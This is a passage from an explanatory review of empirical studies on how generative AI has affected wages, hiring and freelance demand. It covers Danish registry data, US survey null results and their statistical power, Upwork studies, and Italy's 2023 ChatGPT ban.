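The second comparison is between workplaces that encourage chatbot use and workplaces that don't. Employers decide whether to encourage it, so encouragement should depend less on any one worker's prospects. It also has a large effect on how many workers use chatbots. The first version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), reports that 83 percent of encouraged workers have used a chatbot for work, compared with 47 percent of similar workers without encouragement.

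This comparison assumes that employers who encourage chatbot use would otherwise have hired and paid like employers who don't. Within occupations, a firm's age, size, productivity and ownership explain only 1.3 percent of the variation in encouragement, so many similar firms have different policies. However, more productive firms encourage chatbot use somewhat more often, and a firm might adopt such a policy as part of an expansion or cost-cutting plan that the records don't show.

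| Outcome | Comparison | Effects excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings, averaged over a year | Users and non-users | Above 2% |
| Earnings in any single month | Users and non-users | Above 3% |
| Total hours worked | Workplaces with and without encouragement | Above 2% |
| Share of staff aged 22–25 | Workplaces with and without encouragement | Above a third of a percentage point |
| Monthly hiring and departure rates | Workplaces with and without encouragement | Above 0.5% of employment |

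Humlum and Vestergaard also looked for effects on earnings among the people most likely to benefit. They found none for daily users, people who had adopted chatbots by late 2023, people who said they saved over an hour on days when they used one, or workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use, offered training and provided a company chatbot. They found no significant effect in any single occupation either, but those estimates are much less precise. In the 2025 version of the paper, the occupation estimates generally ruled out only effects above 6 percent.

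### From 1 percent to 2 percent

The 2025 version, with records to June 2024, ruled out average effects on earnings larger than 1 percent. The March 2026 version adds six months of records but rules out only effects larger than 2 percent. The estimates are still centered on zero, so the wider margin reflects less precision, not a larger effect. Humlum and Vestergaard don't explain the change, but differences between the two regressions probably account for it.

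The first version estimates one average effect for the whole period since ChatGPT's release. The second estimates separate effects for 2023 and 2024, so each estimate uses fewer months of data. The first version also compares users with all non-users, while the second excludes those whose employers encourage chatbots, so its comparison group is smaller.

The limits for single months also rose, from 2 to 3 percent. The smaller comparison group or the longer period must have contributed, because separate estimates for each year can't explain the increase. People's earnings diverge over time for many reasons, which makes a small effect harder to detect in December 2024 than in June.

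Even the 2 percent limit is somewhat too tight for an effect that builds up slowly. Users' earnings were already growing slightly faster than non-users' before ChatGPT, so the regression subtracts a straight-line trend. But it estimates that trend over the whole period, including the two years after the release, so it can also subtract part of a growing effect.

If chatbots had raised users' earnings steadily from zero in November 2022 to 4 percent in December 2024, the average effect in 2024 would be 3.1 percent. With records from January 2021, the regression would estimate only 1.9 percent. The monthly limit of 3 percent is safer for a gradual effect like this because it isn't corrected for trends, although it includes any lead over non-users that was already growing before chatbots arrived.

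### Time saved and pay

Users report saving about 3 percent of their working hours on average, with marketers reporting about 6 percent and teachers less than 1 percent. Randomized trials in some of these occupations have found productivity gains above 15 percent, but they usually study tasks that suit a chatbot. The typical Danish user uses a chatbot only every third or fourth day.

If employers passed on the full value of a 3 percent time saving, earnings would rise by about 3 percent, and the data rule out a rise that large. But employers rarely pass on that much. The 2025 version cites research in which 5 to 15 percent of a firm's productivity gain reaches its workers' pay, and a Swedish study that found 26 percent for gains specific to one worker. At those rates, a 3 percent saving would raise earnings by 0.15 to 0.8 percent, too little for either version to detect. The null result is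 good evidence that workers don't receive the full value of the time they save, but it can't show whether they receive the usual share or nothing.

Humlum and Vestergaard estimated in 2025 that 3 to 7 percent of the savings reach workers' pay. They based this on workers' own reports of how much chatbots had changed their earnings, and the government records aren't precise enough to check it. About 98 percent of users reported no change.

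Most of the saved time seems to go into more work. About 85 percent of the users who save time spend some of it on other tasks, and fewer than 10 percent use it for longer breaks or more leisure. Some of this work is new. Where employers have done nothing about chatbots, 8 percent of users have taken on new tasks because of them, and the share is roughly twice as high where employers promote them. About 42 percent of the new AI-related tasks involve producing content with AI, and 35 percent involve checking its output or making sure people use it properly. Most of the rest involve fitting chatbots into existing work, for example by writing a company's policy on them.

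Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that employers are adapting to AI by reorganizing work before they change pay or staffing. This is plausible, but the survey counts the people with new tasks without measuring how long those tasks take, so it doesn't show how much of the saved time goes to the new tasks.

### Moves to better-paid occupations

One outcome in the government records did change, namely how much people worked in their current occupation. Between November 2022 and December 2024, this rose by about 4 percent of a full-time job more for users than for non-users, which means that more users had recently moved into their occupation. The link between chatbot use and these moves is strongest in IT support. The earnings of users who switched occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers, and these users tended to move into better-paid occupations where chatbots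 are more useful.

Chatbots may have helped these people do jobs for which they lacked experience, or people who had just started a new job may have turned to chatbots because they had a lot to learn. Humlum and Vestergaard mention both explanations but take the flat pre-trend as a sign of a real effect. The flat pre-trend is evidence against the idea that chatbot users have always changed jobs more often, but it doesn't help rule out that starting a new job led people to use chatbots, because someone who changed occupation in 2021 was no longer a beginner when chatbots arrived.

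The 12-point figure is even harder to attribute to AI because it compares users who switched occupations with all other workers, most of whom did not switch. People often change occupations because the new job pays better, so the right comparison would be with non-users who also switched.

### What pay and hours can miss

Humlum and Vestergaard drew their survey sample in June 2024 from people working in the 11 occupations. The comparison of users with non-users therefore leaves out people who had already lost such a job and left the occupation, as well as graduates who never got one. The workplace comparison covers these groups better, because hiring rates and the share of young staff would fall if an employer stopped recruiting beginners.

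Wages may also need more time to respond. Most of these workers negotiate their pay once a year, so they had at most two or three rounds between ChatGPT's release and the end of 2024. Most employers' chatbot initiatives began between the surveys of late 2023 and late 2024, so many workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had done so for about a year or less when the records ended. Recorded hours are an even less sensitive measure, because a clerk who finishes her work an hour early is usually still paid for the full day, and her recorded hours stay the same.

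Comparing users with non-users misses any effect that the two groups share. Humlum and Vestergaard call this shared effect the "missing intercept" and argue that it is small. In their model of the labor market, chatbots affect non-users only by changing users' productivity and pay or the number of people adopting firms employ. If neither pay nor employment changes, non-users should be unaffected. They also report that the 11 occupations kept a stable share of about 20 percent of all hours worked in Denmark, which makes a large fall in demand for these occupations unlikely.

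That argument is less convincing for small groups such as new graduates, whose losses would hardly change the 20 percent. The model also assumes that a chatbot contributes only when a worker prompts it. That was a fair description of most tools in 2024, but it is less accurate for later systems that carry out whole tasks on their own, and the study has no data on those.

### Why adopting firms are hard to compare with others

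Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen say that comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't is a promising way to isolate its effects. But they also cite four difficulties that Chandar and Klein Teeselink set out in 2026: selection into adoption, poor measurement of AI use, anticipation and market-wide effects.

Selection can run in either direction. *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's impact on labor, points out that labor shortages and rising wages can lead firms to invest in AI. A firm that can't find programmers might buy a coding assistant, and its unfilled vacancies would look like an effect of the assistant.

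*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), a study of firms that adopted the coding tool GitHub Copilot, shows how badly this can distort results. Adopters had hired unusually fast during the technology boom of 2021 and 2022, and their hiring then fell back toward that of other firms. Comparing the two groups before and after ChatGPT's release gives a 10.1 percent relative decline in adopters' hiring. Standard comparisons can show AI increasing employment if they measure the number of employees instead of hiring. For example, a firm with 100 employees might hire 20 people in 2021, 20 in 2022 and 10 in 2023, and lose nobody. Its hiring would halve in 2023, but its workforce would still grow to 150.

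Few data sets record who uses AI. Some researchers look for firms whose job postings ask for generative AI skills, but Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that this captures ordinary chatbot use, which needs no specialist. Their survey measures use much better, but it doesn't record when each person started. The analysis therefore treats someone who first tried a chatbot in autumn 2024 as a user from late 2022, which dilutes any effect. Many workers also use chatbots without their employer's encouragement, so the workplace comparison is between more use and less use.

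Anticipation means that employers act on what they expect AI to do. For example, a bank might stop recruiting trainees, without adopting anything, because its directors expect AI to do trainees' jobs in three years. If banks do this whether or not they encourage chatbots, comparing the two groups shows no effect. Market-wide effects are spillovers between firms, as when an adopting firm wins customers from a competitor that then cuts staff.

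### Does the Danish null contradict the US findings?

The null result for pay is consistent with the American payroll study, which also found little divergence in base pay. The two studies' findings differ on young workers' jobs.

| | US payroll study | Danish study |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Number of jobs held by 22- to 25-year-olds | Their share of jobs at a workplace |
| Comparison | More and less exposed occupations | Workplaces with and without encouragement, within occupations |
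| Workers covered | Full-time staff of ADP's clients | 11 exposed occupations |
| Records end | June 2026 | December 2024 |

The two studies could both be right, since Danish employment of young workers also fell in software development, law, marketing and several other exposed occupations. But in the Danish data, workplaces that encouraged chatbot use didn't reduce their share of young staff more than other workplaces did. This counts against the idea that firms stop hiring beginners once they adopt AI. It is much weaker evidence against a hiring freeze driven by expectations, which Humlum and Vestergaard mention as a possible cause.

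They calculate that AI adoption can explain at most a small part of the Danish decline. The share of workers aged 22–25 in the 11 occupations was about 8 percent in October 2022 and had fallen by about 0.6 percentage points by December 2024. If encouragement to use chatbots lowered that share by 0.33 percentage points, the most the confidence interval allows, and 43 percent of workplaces encourage their use, the total effect is 0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 points, or nearly a quarter of the decline.

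This calculation assumes that chatbots had no effect at the other workplaces, where almost half of workers use them. If the effect is instead proportional to the share of workers who have used a chatbot (83 percent with encouragement and 47 percent without), a 36-point difference in use would correspond to a third of a point in young workers' share. Average use across all workplaces is about 62 percent, so the total effect could be as large as 0.33 × 62/36 = 0.57 points, almost the entire decline. The same method gives 0.34 points for daily use, which is 21 percent with encouragement and 8 percent without. These are extreme values and the best estimate is still close to zero, but the upper limit is well above 0.14.

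An effect limited to software developers could also easily be missed in the average, because they made up only 10 percent of the 2024 respondents. Office clerks and teachers made up 48 percent, and Danish schools are unlikely to have replaced young teachers with chatbots. The separate estimates for software developers show no significant effect, but they are imprecise.

The difference in period could also matter. With the broadest controls, the American declines became statistically significant only in 2024, the last year of the Danish records, and the raw gap has widened since.

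Institutions seem a less likely explanation. Collective agreements cover 81 percent of Danish workers, which could slow changes in pay, but hiring and firing are about as cheap as in the United States. *Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) finds that in neighboring Sweden, the age mix of employers' staff shifted after generative AI arrived, without a matching fall in total demand for labor. Nordic labor markets evidently don't prevent such a shift.

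## US surveys that found no job losses, and what they can rule out

American payroll and government records show that employment has weakened for young workers in AI-exposed jobs. Comparisons that cover workers of all ages mostly show no such weakening. Most of these comparisons use the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. It covers the whole country, including the self-employed and people out of work, but its sample is small.

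### Unemployment rates and the mix of jobs

Eckhardt and Goldschlag of EIG, a Washington policy group, divided occupations into fifths by their AIOE scores and compared the groups' unemployment rates. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?* (2026), a brief from Stanford's institute for economic policy research, extends the calculation into 2026.

| Rise in unemployment since 2022 (percentage points) | To early 2025 | To 2026 |
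|---|---|---|
| Most exposed fifth | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Least exposed fifth | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Difference | −0.64 | −0.08 |

SIEPR's economists see a generally weakening job market, which is a fair description of the period as a whole. But exposed workers had been doing clearly better, and that advantage has almost disappeared. They also started with lower unemployment, so a similar percentage-point rise is proportionally larger for them. These are raw rates, and some of the change could be seasonal or due to chance.

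Eckhardt and Goldschlag also found no sign that exposed workers were leaving the labor force or moving to less exposed occupations more often than before. With two of their five exposure scores, unemployment rose 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points more among the most exposed workers. Eckhardt and Goldschlag caution that even a clear difference would not have shown that AI was the cause.

Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure with the 30 percent with none. Unemployment has risen slightly more among the exposed than among the unexposed since ChatGPT's release, but the difference is not statistically significant. They estimate they could detect a difference of about 1 percentage point. Unemployment in the exposed group is about 3 percent, so they would detect a doubling like the national one in 2007–2009.

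A slow loss of jobs might not show up clearly in an occupation's unemployment rate. In one calculation in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) assume that a quarter of lost jobs put someone into unemployment, and that 45 percent of the unemployed find work or stop looking each month. Suppose an occupation with 10,000 workers loses 100 jobs a month. Each month 25 more people become unemployed, but the number still unemployed levels off at about 56, because by then about 25 people also leave unemployment each month. After 39 months the occupation has lost 3,900 jobs, but its unemployment rate has risen by less than 1 percentage point, so researchers have to count jobs to detect a loss like that.

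The first report from the Yale Budget Lab's widely quoted tracker measured how the mix of occupations had changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The researchers explained at Brookings that large-scale automation should have reduced the number of people working in the most vulnerable jobs, but they found broad stability. *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the mix was still not changing unusually fast by early 2026. People from exposed jobs were also not staying unemployed for longer, although Kaymak's Cleveland Fed study found longer searches. *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Budget Lab's October update again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment.

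However, the occupational mix is an insensitive measure of job losses. If a fifth of all workers are in highly exposed jobs and one in twenty of those jobs disappears, such jobs fall from 20 to 19.2 percent of employment. A change of less than a point over several years is hard to distinguish from the ordinary growth and decline of occupations.

Eckhardt and Goldschlag describe a case in which any comparison between occupations would be misleading. A firm has one highly skilled worker in an exposed job and two less skilled colleagues. AI takes over a third of the skilled worker's tasks, which gives her time to do some of her colleagues' work, and the firm lets one of them go. AI has eliminated a job, but not the exposed worker's. To look for such losses, they compared whole industries and found that employment had grown steadily in those with the most exposed workers.

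### Vacancies, layoffs and pay

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, tested whether AI had reduced vacancies and increased layoffs. They used job postings up to February 2025 and CPS records of people leaving work up to November 2025, grouped into 85 broad occupations. They surveyed about 25,000 workers and used the results to predict each occupation's AI adoption rate from its GPT-4 exposure score. They avoided actual adoption rates because struggling firms may push staff to use AI. But predicted adoption is only the exposure score in different units, so it keeps any bias in the score.

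| Effect of 10 points more predicted adoption | Estimate | Largest harm the interval allows |
|---|---|---|
| Job postings | −2.7% | about −8% |
| Workers becoming unemployed each month | +0.14 points | +0.37 points |

Neither estimate is statistically significant. Hartley and colleagues conclude that they can rule out anything close to the displacement people fear, but the limits in the table are looser than that suggests. About 1.1 percent of workers go from a job into unemployment in a typical month, and the limits are consistent with that rate rising by a third.

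The paper's own survey shows how loose these limits are. Workers in more exposed occupations put their chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 21 percent on average, compared with 16 percent in less exposed ones. If both groups were right, the exposed group's monthly rate of job loss would be about 0.25 percentage points higher. A gap of that size is within the confidence interval if predicted adoption differs by 10 percentage points between the groups, which is plausible. The comparison could therefore easily have missed the job losses workers feared, although the abstract states that the fears "are not borne out". Many of the workers were also predicting events after the data end.

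The result for postings depends on the exposure score. With Anthropic's observed exposure, postings fall by 11 percent for every 10 points of predicted adoption, significant at the 1 percent level. Hartley and colleagues give this estimate little weight because firms that need to cut costs may adopt AI for that reason. That is a reasonable objection to a usage-based score, but the null result for postings is still not robust to changing the score, contrary to the paper's introduction.

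The only large gain reported by a study of this kind is in pay. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) uses CPS data from January 2010 to August 2025. It counts an occupation as exposed if an above-median share of its tasks appears in Claude conversations.

| Effect of high exposure | Simple difference-in-differences | Synthetic difference-in-differences |
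|---|---|---|
| Weekly earnings, in 2010 dollars | +$96 | +$89 |
| Unemployment rate | +1.2 points | +0.2 points |

Unemployment among more and less exposed workers was clearly on different paths before ChatGPT, so the simple estimate, though alarming, is not good evidence of a causal effect. Less exposed workers were probably still recovering from the 2008–09 recession in the early years of the data, and the pandemic hit them harder. Their unemployment therefore had further to fall, which makes the more exposed group look worse by comparison. Reweighting the comparison occupations to match the more exposed group's earlier path removes most of the estimated effect.

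The gain in earnings survives the reweighting, but a change in how the survey records high pay could also distort it. To protect privacy, the survey hides the exact pay of its highest earners. Until April 2024 it recorded anyone earning more than $2,884 a week as earning exactly that amount, and since then it has assigned the top 3 percent of earners their average pay. Chen and colleagues mention the change but describe no correction for it.

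If one in twenty workers in an exposed occupation earns more than $2,884, and those workers average $5,000, the new rule raises the occupation's average by about $106 (2,116/20) without any change in pay. In 2010 prices, and averaged over all 33 months after ChatGPT's release, that is roughly $40, nearly half of the reported effect. The rule doesn't affect the average in occupations with no such earners. Average earnings in exposed occupations also rose sharply in 2024 and 2025, and the new rule was in force for most of that period.

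*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the investment firm Apollo, also uses Claude data but reaches the opposite conclusion on pay. It finds that real wage growth in heavily exposed occupations fell by 6.7 percent after 2023, with the fall concentrated among low earners, and it finds no detectable effect on employment. Because the two studies use similar exposure data and get opposite results, they are not a good basis for claiming that AI has raised or lowered wages.

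### The smallest effect a survey can detect

An estimate that is not statistically significant has a confidence interval that includes zero, but the data are also compatible with the many other values in that interval. Suppose the share of hours AI saves is 3 percentage points higher for exposed workers than for other workers, and employers cut jobs in proportion to the hours saved. Employment in exposed occupations would then fall by about 3 percent relative to other occupations. A survey that finds no change, plus or minus 4 percent, cannot rule out this fall, even though it is the largest that the time savings alone could produce.

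Such a survey would usually miss a true fall of 3 percent. An interval of plus or minus 4 percent means a standard error of about 2 points, so the survey would find a statistically significant fall only about a third of the time. The chance of detecting a real effect is called statistical power, and researchers usually aim for 80 percent. That requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors, or 5.6 percent in this example.

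The fall that a survey should look for depends on how much more exposed workers use AI. If AI reduces employment in proportion to the time people spend with it, then

smallest detectable loss per hour of AI use = 2.8 × standard error / gap in the share of hours spent with AI

With a standard error of 2 points and a gap of 10 points, the survey can reliably detect job losses only if each hour of AI use removes at least 0.56 hours of employment. If the gap is 20 points, that threshold falls to 0.28 hours.

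Halving the standard error takes four times as many respondents, and a larger sample reduces only the error that comes from interviewing too few people. Employment in whole occupations also rises and falls for reasons unrelated to AI, and with only a few hundred occupations, these changes may not average out. If programming jobs decline for such a reason, interviewing more programmers doesn't correct the estimate.

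The gap in AI use between groups of occupations depends on how much their exposure differs. Comparing only the most and least exposed occupations widens the gap but leaves fewer workers to compare. Grouping jobs into broad categories, as Hartley and colleagues did, narrows it by averaging programmers with less exposed workers in the same category.

Brookings points out that small samples are a particular problem for narrow groups, such as young workers in exposed jobs. Fairlie and Wu's null result for recent graduates' unemployment held even when they included people who want a job but aren't looking for one. Their result is compatible with the 5-point fall in initial employment reported in *Graduating into Disruption*, because that fall is for graduates with the most AI-exposed majors, while Fairlie and Wu looked at recent graduates in general.

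### If every saved hour became a lost job

Meng and Chen use this kind of reasoning to ask what the published null results rule out. Their benchmark is "full conversion", in which all the time workers report saving with AI turns into lower employment. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, American workers aged 18 to 64 spent 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their hours using generative AI and reported saving 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours, or a little over 20 minutes for each hour of use.

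They model the change in an occupation's employment, L, as

Δlog L = −q × D × u

u is the occupation's observed exposure, and D converts exposure into a share of working hours. In their version of the Budget Lab's comparison, D is 0.46, so people in an occupation with an exposure of 0.3 spend about 14 percent of their hours with AI. The response q is the employment lost per unit of AI time. Under full conversion, q equals the time saved per hour of AI use, which is 0.36 for the dates in this comparison.

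Meng and Chen re-estimated the comparison from the CPS. Between early 2022 and early 2026, employment grew 1.3 percent more in more exposed occupations than in less exposed ones, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −5.0 to +7.6 percent. Their figures imply that workers in the more exposed group spend about 13 percentage points more of their time using AI. The lower bound, a 5 percent fall, corresponds to a q of 5.0/13, or about 0.39. Full conversion would have produced a fall of 0.36 × 13, about 4.6 percent, just inside the interval.

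They repeated the exercise for a design by Bharat Chandar, who co-wrote the payroll study, and for a government survey of employers that covers 686 occupations. The last column below follows from their figures.

| Comparison | Estimate and 95% interval | Fall expected under full conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Budget Lab design, CPS, 2022–2026 | +1.3% (−5.0 to +7.6) | 4.6% |
| Chandar design, CPS, 2022–2025 | +0.6% (−4.9 to +6.3) | 3.7% |
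| Employer survey, 2022–2025, per SD of exposure | −0.7% (−2.2 to +0.8) | 1.2–1.4% |

None of the three rules out full conversion. The employer survey's null result also depends on comparing occupations within the same broad group. Without that control, employment growth is 2.7 percent lower for each additional standard deviation of exposure, a statistically significant difference. But the same regression gives −1.6 percent for 2016–2019, so part of that difference probably predates generative AI.

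The calculation is valid only if every occupation responds in the same way to time spent using AI and nothing else that affects employment is related to exposure. There must also be no spillovers that depend on exposure, such as displaced workers moving into less exposed jobs, and the workers who reported their AI use must be comparable with those in the employment data.

The most doubtful assumption is that AI hours rise in proportion to observed exposure. Meng and Chen checked this across 22 broad occupation groups and found a slope of 0.23 (95 percent interval −0.09 to 0.56), where 1 means exact proportionality. If the same slope applied to individual occupations, the gap in AI use would be about 3 points instead of 13, and full conversion would reduce employment by only about 1 percent. The Budget Lab comparison could exclude full conversion only if the slope were above 1.10. The relationship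 may be steeper across individual occupations than across broad groups, but this evidence suggests the null results exclude even less than the main calculation implies.

Meng and Chen acknowledge that they made key choices after seeing the relevant results, including which occupations to include, how to weight them and how to match old occupation codes with new ones. One result also depended on how many times they resampled the data to estimate the margin of error. With 499 resamples, a version of the analysis that removes the 2015–2019 trend ruled out full conversion, but with almost two million it did not.

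The difference between 0.39 and 0.36 is therefore too small to support a conclusion, and another reasonable set of choices could put the bound slightly below the benchmark. Either way, smaller losses would remain possible. If half of the saved hours had become lost jobs, employment in the exposed group would have fallen by 2.3 percent, well inside the interval. The same comparison for 2015–2019, before chatbots existed, has an interval from −5.0 to +6.1 percent, so a fall of 2 or 3 percent would not stand out from ordinary changes in employment in these occupations.

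Null results will become more informative as people use AI more. If the exposed group's extra AI time doubled to 26 percent of its hours, and all the time saved led to job cuts, the group's employment would fall by about 9 percent. An equally precise survey that again found no fall could rule out a decline that large.

### Losses too large to miss

The surveys do rule out much larger losses. If exposed occupations had lost even a tenth of their jobs relative to other occupations, the loss would be far outside the CPS interval. SIEPR cites a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could eliminate half of white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 20 percent. The surveys can't refute that prediction, but they show that no losses on that scale had occurred by early 2026.

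Sudden mass layoffs would be just as obvious in the unemployment figures. Massenkoff and McCrory calculate that if the most exposed tenth of workers had all lost their jobs, unemployment would have risen from 3 to 43 percent in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, and from 4 to 13 percent nationally. Losses spread evenly across all occupations would not show up in a comparison between groups, but they would still raise the national rate.

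Employers' accounts also suggest that the effects so far are small. In the surveys that EIG cites, about 95 percent of firms reported that AI had no net effect on their headcount, and the rest were about equally divided between increases and decreases. According to Rogelberg, employers blamed AI for 55,000 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2025, or 4.5 percent of the cuts they announced. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, suspects that some of these employers were using AI as an excuse for earlier over-hiring.

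Very large job losses were never likely at this level of use, however. Even if employers had cut jobs to match all the hours that workers reported saving by mid-2026, about one job in 45 would have disappeared. The absence of mass unemployment is good evidence against claims that it had already begun, but little evidence of what would happen if AI did a third of the country's work.

The CPS results also do not contradict the losses among young workers. The 19 percent shortfall that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report is for an age group that makes up only 7.4 percent of the workers in their sample. It would therefore lower total employment in exposed occupations by roughly 1.4 percent, which none of the CPS comparisons could distinguish from zero.

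## Freelance sites after ChatGPT's release, and Italy's 2023 ban

Surveys of ordinary jobs can miss early effects of AI because employers change their staff slowly, while a client on a freelance site can stop ordering articles within a week. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, written by the researchers behind one of the main freelance studies, adds that most regular jobs combine tasks a chatbot can do with tasks it can't. Freelance sites sell many of these tasks separately, so a drop in demand should appear there first. Italy's ban is an even sharper test, because ChatGPT was unavailable there for four weeks in spring 2023 and then came back.

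### Writers, programmers and designers for hire

In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) collected the work histories of about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest freelance sites, from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared people who offer writing, editing and proofreading with freelancers in less affected occupations. They report that after ChatGPT's release, writers' monthly jobs fell 2 percent and their monthly earnings fell 5.2 percent relative to the comparison group. Freelancers with strong records lost at least as much as the rest.

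The 2 percent probably understates the fall in jobs by a wide margin. Most freelancers start no new job in a typical month, and zero has no logarithm, so Hui and colleagues use a function that resembles the logarithm for large numbers but is also defined at zero. When most values are zero, its coefficient can't be read as a percentage change. They also report that the chance of starting any job in a month fell by about 10 percent, and that the number of jobs in months with work fell by 4.7 percent. Together, these imply that the total fell by roughly 14 percent (0.90 × 0.953 = 0.86). The earnings figure has the same problem, and it would have been different if they had measured earnings in cents instead of dollars.

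Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, analyzed 1.4 million job posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large, unnamed site. Posts measure demand more directly than freelancers' histories do, although clients on this site award as few as a quarter of the jobs they post. After ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding jobs fell 21 percent relative to "manual-intensive" ones. Writing posts fell 30 percent, software, app and web development posts 21 percent, and engineering posts 10 percent. After the release of image generators, graphic design posts fell 18 percent and 3D modeling posts 16 percent.

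Both studies cover early tools, since their data end within eight months of ChatGPT's release, long before clients could give an AI agent a whole software project.

### A comparison group that was also shrinking

The manual-intensive group in Demirci and colleagues' study consists of data entry, video services and audio services. Posts fell in all three, so the estimates depend on which one serves as the comparison. The table uses the study's averages of the log number of weekly posts per country, before and after ChatGPT's release.

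| | Change | Change minus that in data entry | Change minus that in video services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | −0.49 | −0.25 | −0.42 |
| Software, app and web development | −0.36 | −0.12 | −0.29 |
| Engineering | −0.24 | 0.00 | −0.17 |

Engineering lost nothing compared with data entry, but neither data entry nor video is obviously the right comparison. Chatbots can do some data entry, which would make the losses elsewhere look too small. Demand for video may have been growing for reasons unrelated to AI, which would make those losses look too large. Writing fell much further than either category, so its decline is the least likely to be due to the choice of comparison.

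Demand after the pandemic also differed by category. Posts for software work fell during a technology downturn that began months before ChatGPT's release. The results for image generators have a similar weakness. Hui and colleagues find almost the same losses among designers as among writers, and they find this reassuring because the date and the workers are different. But they date the image generators from April 2022, around when American job postings for AI-exposed occupations in general peaked. Their data start only in January 2022, which leaves very few months for checking pre-trends.

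Demirci and colleagues left out social media marketing, search engine optimization and statistical analysis because these categories were already following different trends. They report that including them hardly changes the estimates, but the flat pre-trend is less reassuring because they removed categories that didn't have one.

Freelancers also move between categories. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarizes research by Yiu and colleagues in which freelancers bid on fewer jobs after generative AI arrived, changed which jobs they applied for and sometimes left the site. If writers start bidding on data entry, the people already doing it get fewer jobs, so comparing the two groups makes the writers' loss look smaller. Clients can make the loss look larger, for example by using the money they save on articles to buy more videos, if video makers are the comparison group.

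Hui and colleagues saw freelancers' profiles only as they stood in April 2023. A writer who had relabeled herself as a marketer by then could count as a marketer for the whole period, and one who had closed her account is missing from the data. The researchers also couldn't see work outside Upwork. They cite evidence that freelancers rarely use several sites, but it dates from 2017, and writers who had just lost clients may have looked for work elsewhere.

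### What the data to 2026 add

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) tracks spending on seven freelance marketplaces, including Upwork and Fiverr, by customers of Ramp, the business-expense company where Stevens works. The data can therefore follow clients across sites. The marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66 percent in late 2021 to 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent. Clients switching among these sites can't explain the fall, although clients who started hiring the same freelancers directly would produce the same pattern. The decline in total marketplace spending also began later than the shares suggest, in 2024. Before then, the marketplaces' share fell because firms' other spending grew faster.

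Stevens also estimates that the firms most dependent on freelancers spent 3 cents more on AI for every dollar they cut from freelancing. He ranks firms by the share of their spending that went to freelancers in the second quarter of 2022. A firm in the middle of a large freelance project that quarter is placed in the top group, and its freelance spending falls when the project ends, with or without AI. Stevens acknowledges a possible pre-trend in this group. The figure for the next group down is 30 cents, so 3 cents is not a reliable estimate of the cost of replacing freelancers with AI.

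*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by OpenAI and Upwork, compared what people use ChatGPT for with what clients post on Upwork. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, content-writing posts fell at more than twice the rate of posts overall. Simple substitution, in which work that is relatively common on ChatGPT loses share on Upwork and other work gains it, fits 43 of the 63 categories.

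Some shifts in freelance demand have little to do with what a chatbot can do. From early 2025 to early 2026, web development's share of Upwork's posts fell by 2.0 percentage points and mobile development's rose by 2.3, though AI can write code for both. Chin and colleagues rightly call their evidence descriptive, but it suggests that the early fall in demand for writers was not a brief reaction to a new technology.

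### Four weeks without ChatGPT

According to *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (2024), ChatGPT was inaccessible in Italy from March 31 to April 28, 2023, because the data protection authority objected to how OpenAI collected and processed personal data. The timing therefore had nothing to do with how Italian workers were doing. Everyone in the country also lost official access at once, which largely removes the problem of selection into adoption.

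Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported within weeks that the ban had cut Italian developers' output by around 50 percent for two business days. They followed more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. But the 50 percent figure covers only releases (finished versions of a program that others can download) by users who listed an employer or other organization.

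On an average day 2.4 percent of these users published a release, and the ban lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.2 points, so the ban could have reduced the share by anywhere from about a tenth to nine-tenths. Three other measures of these users' activity did not change significantly, nor did any of the four measures for users without an affiliation. If the ban had no effect and the eight tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be about one in three.

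Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which compares the output of over 36,000 GitHub users in the four working days before the ban and the four after it. They found no significant effect on overall output. But among users who had joined GitHub since 2017, the share producing anything on a given day rose by 1.9 percentage points from an average of 23.4 percent, perhaps because they no longer wasted time on ChatGPT's wrong answers.

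A placebo test weakens that result. The same calculation for the week before Easter 2022, when ChatGPT did not exist, gives a rise of 1.6 points. Neither estimate is precise, and newer Italian programmers may work more than their neighbors just before Easter. The evidence that projects accepted more of these users' code is stronger, because the result remains statistically significant after a correction for the number of outcomes tested and the placebo estimate is less than half as large. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) still cites the 2023 paper for the superseded finding, a "significant drop in coding productivity".

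### What the return of access adds

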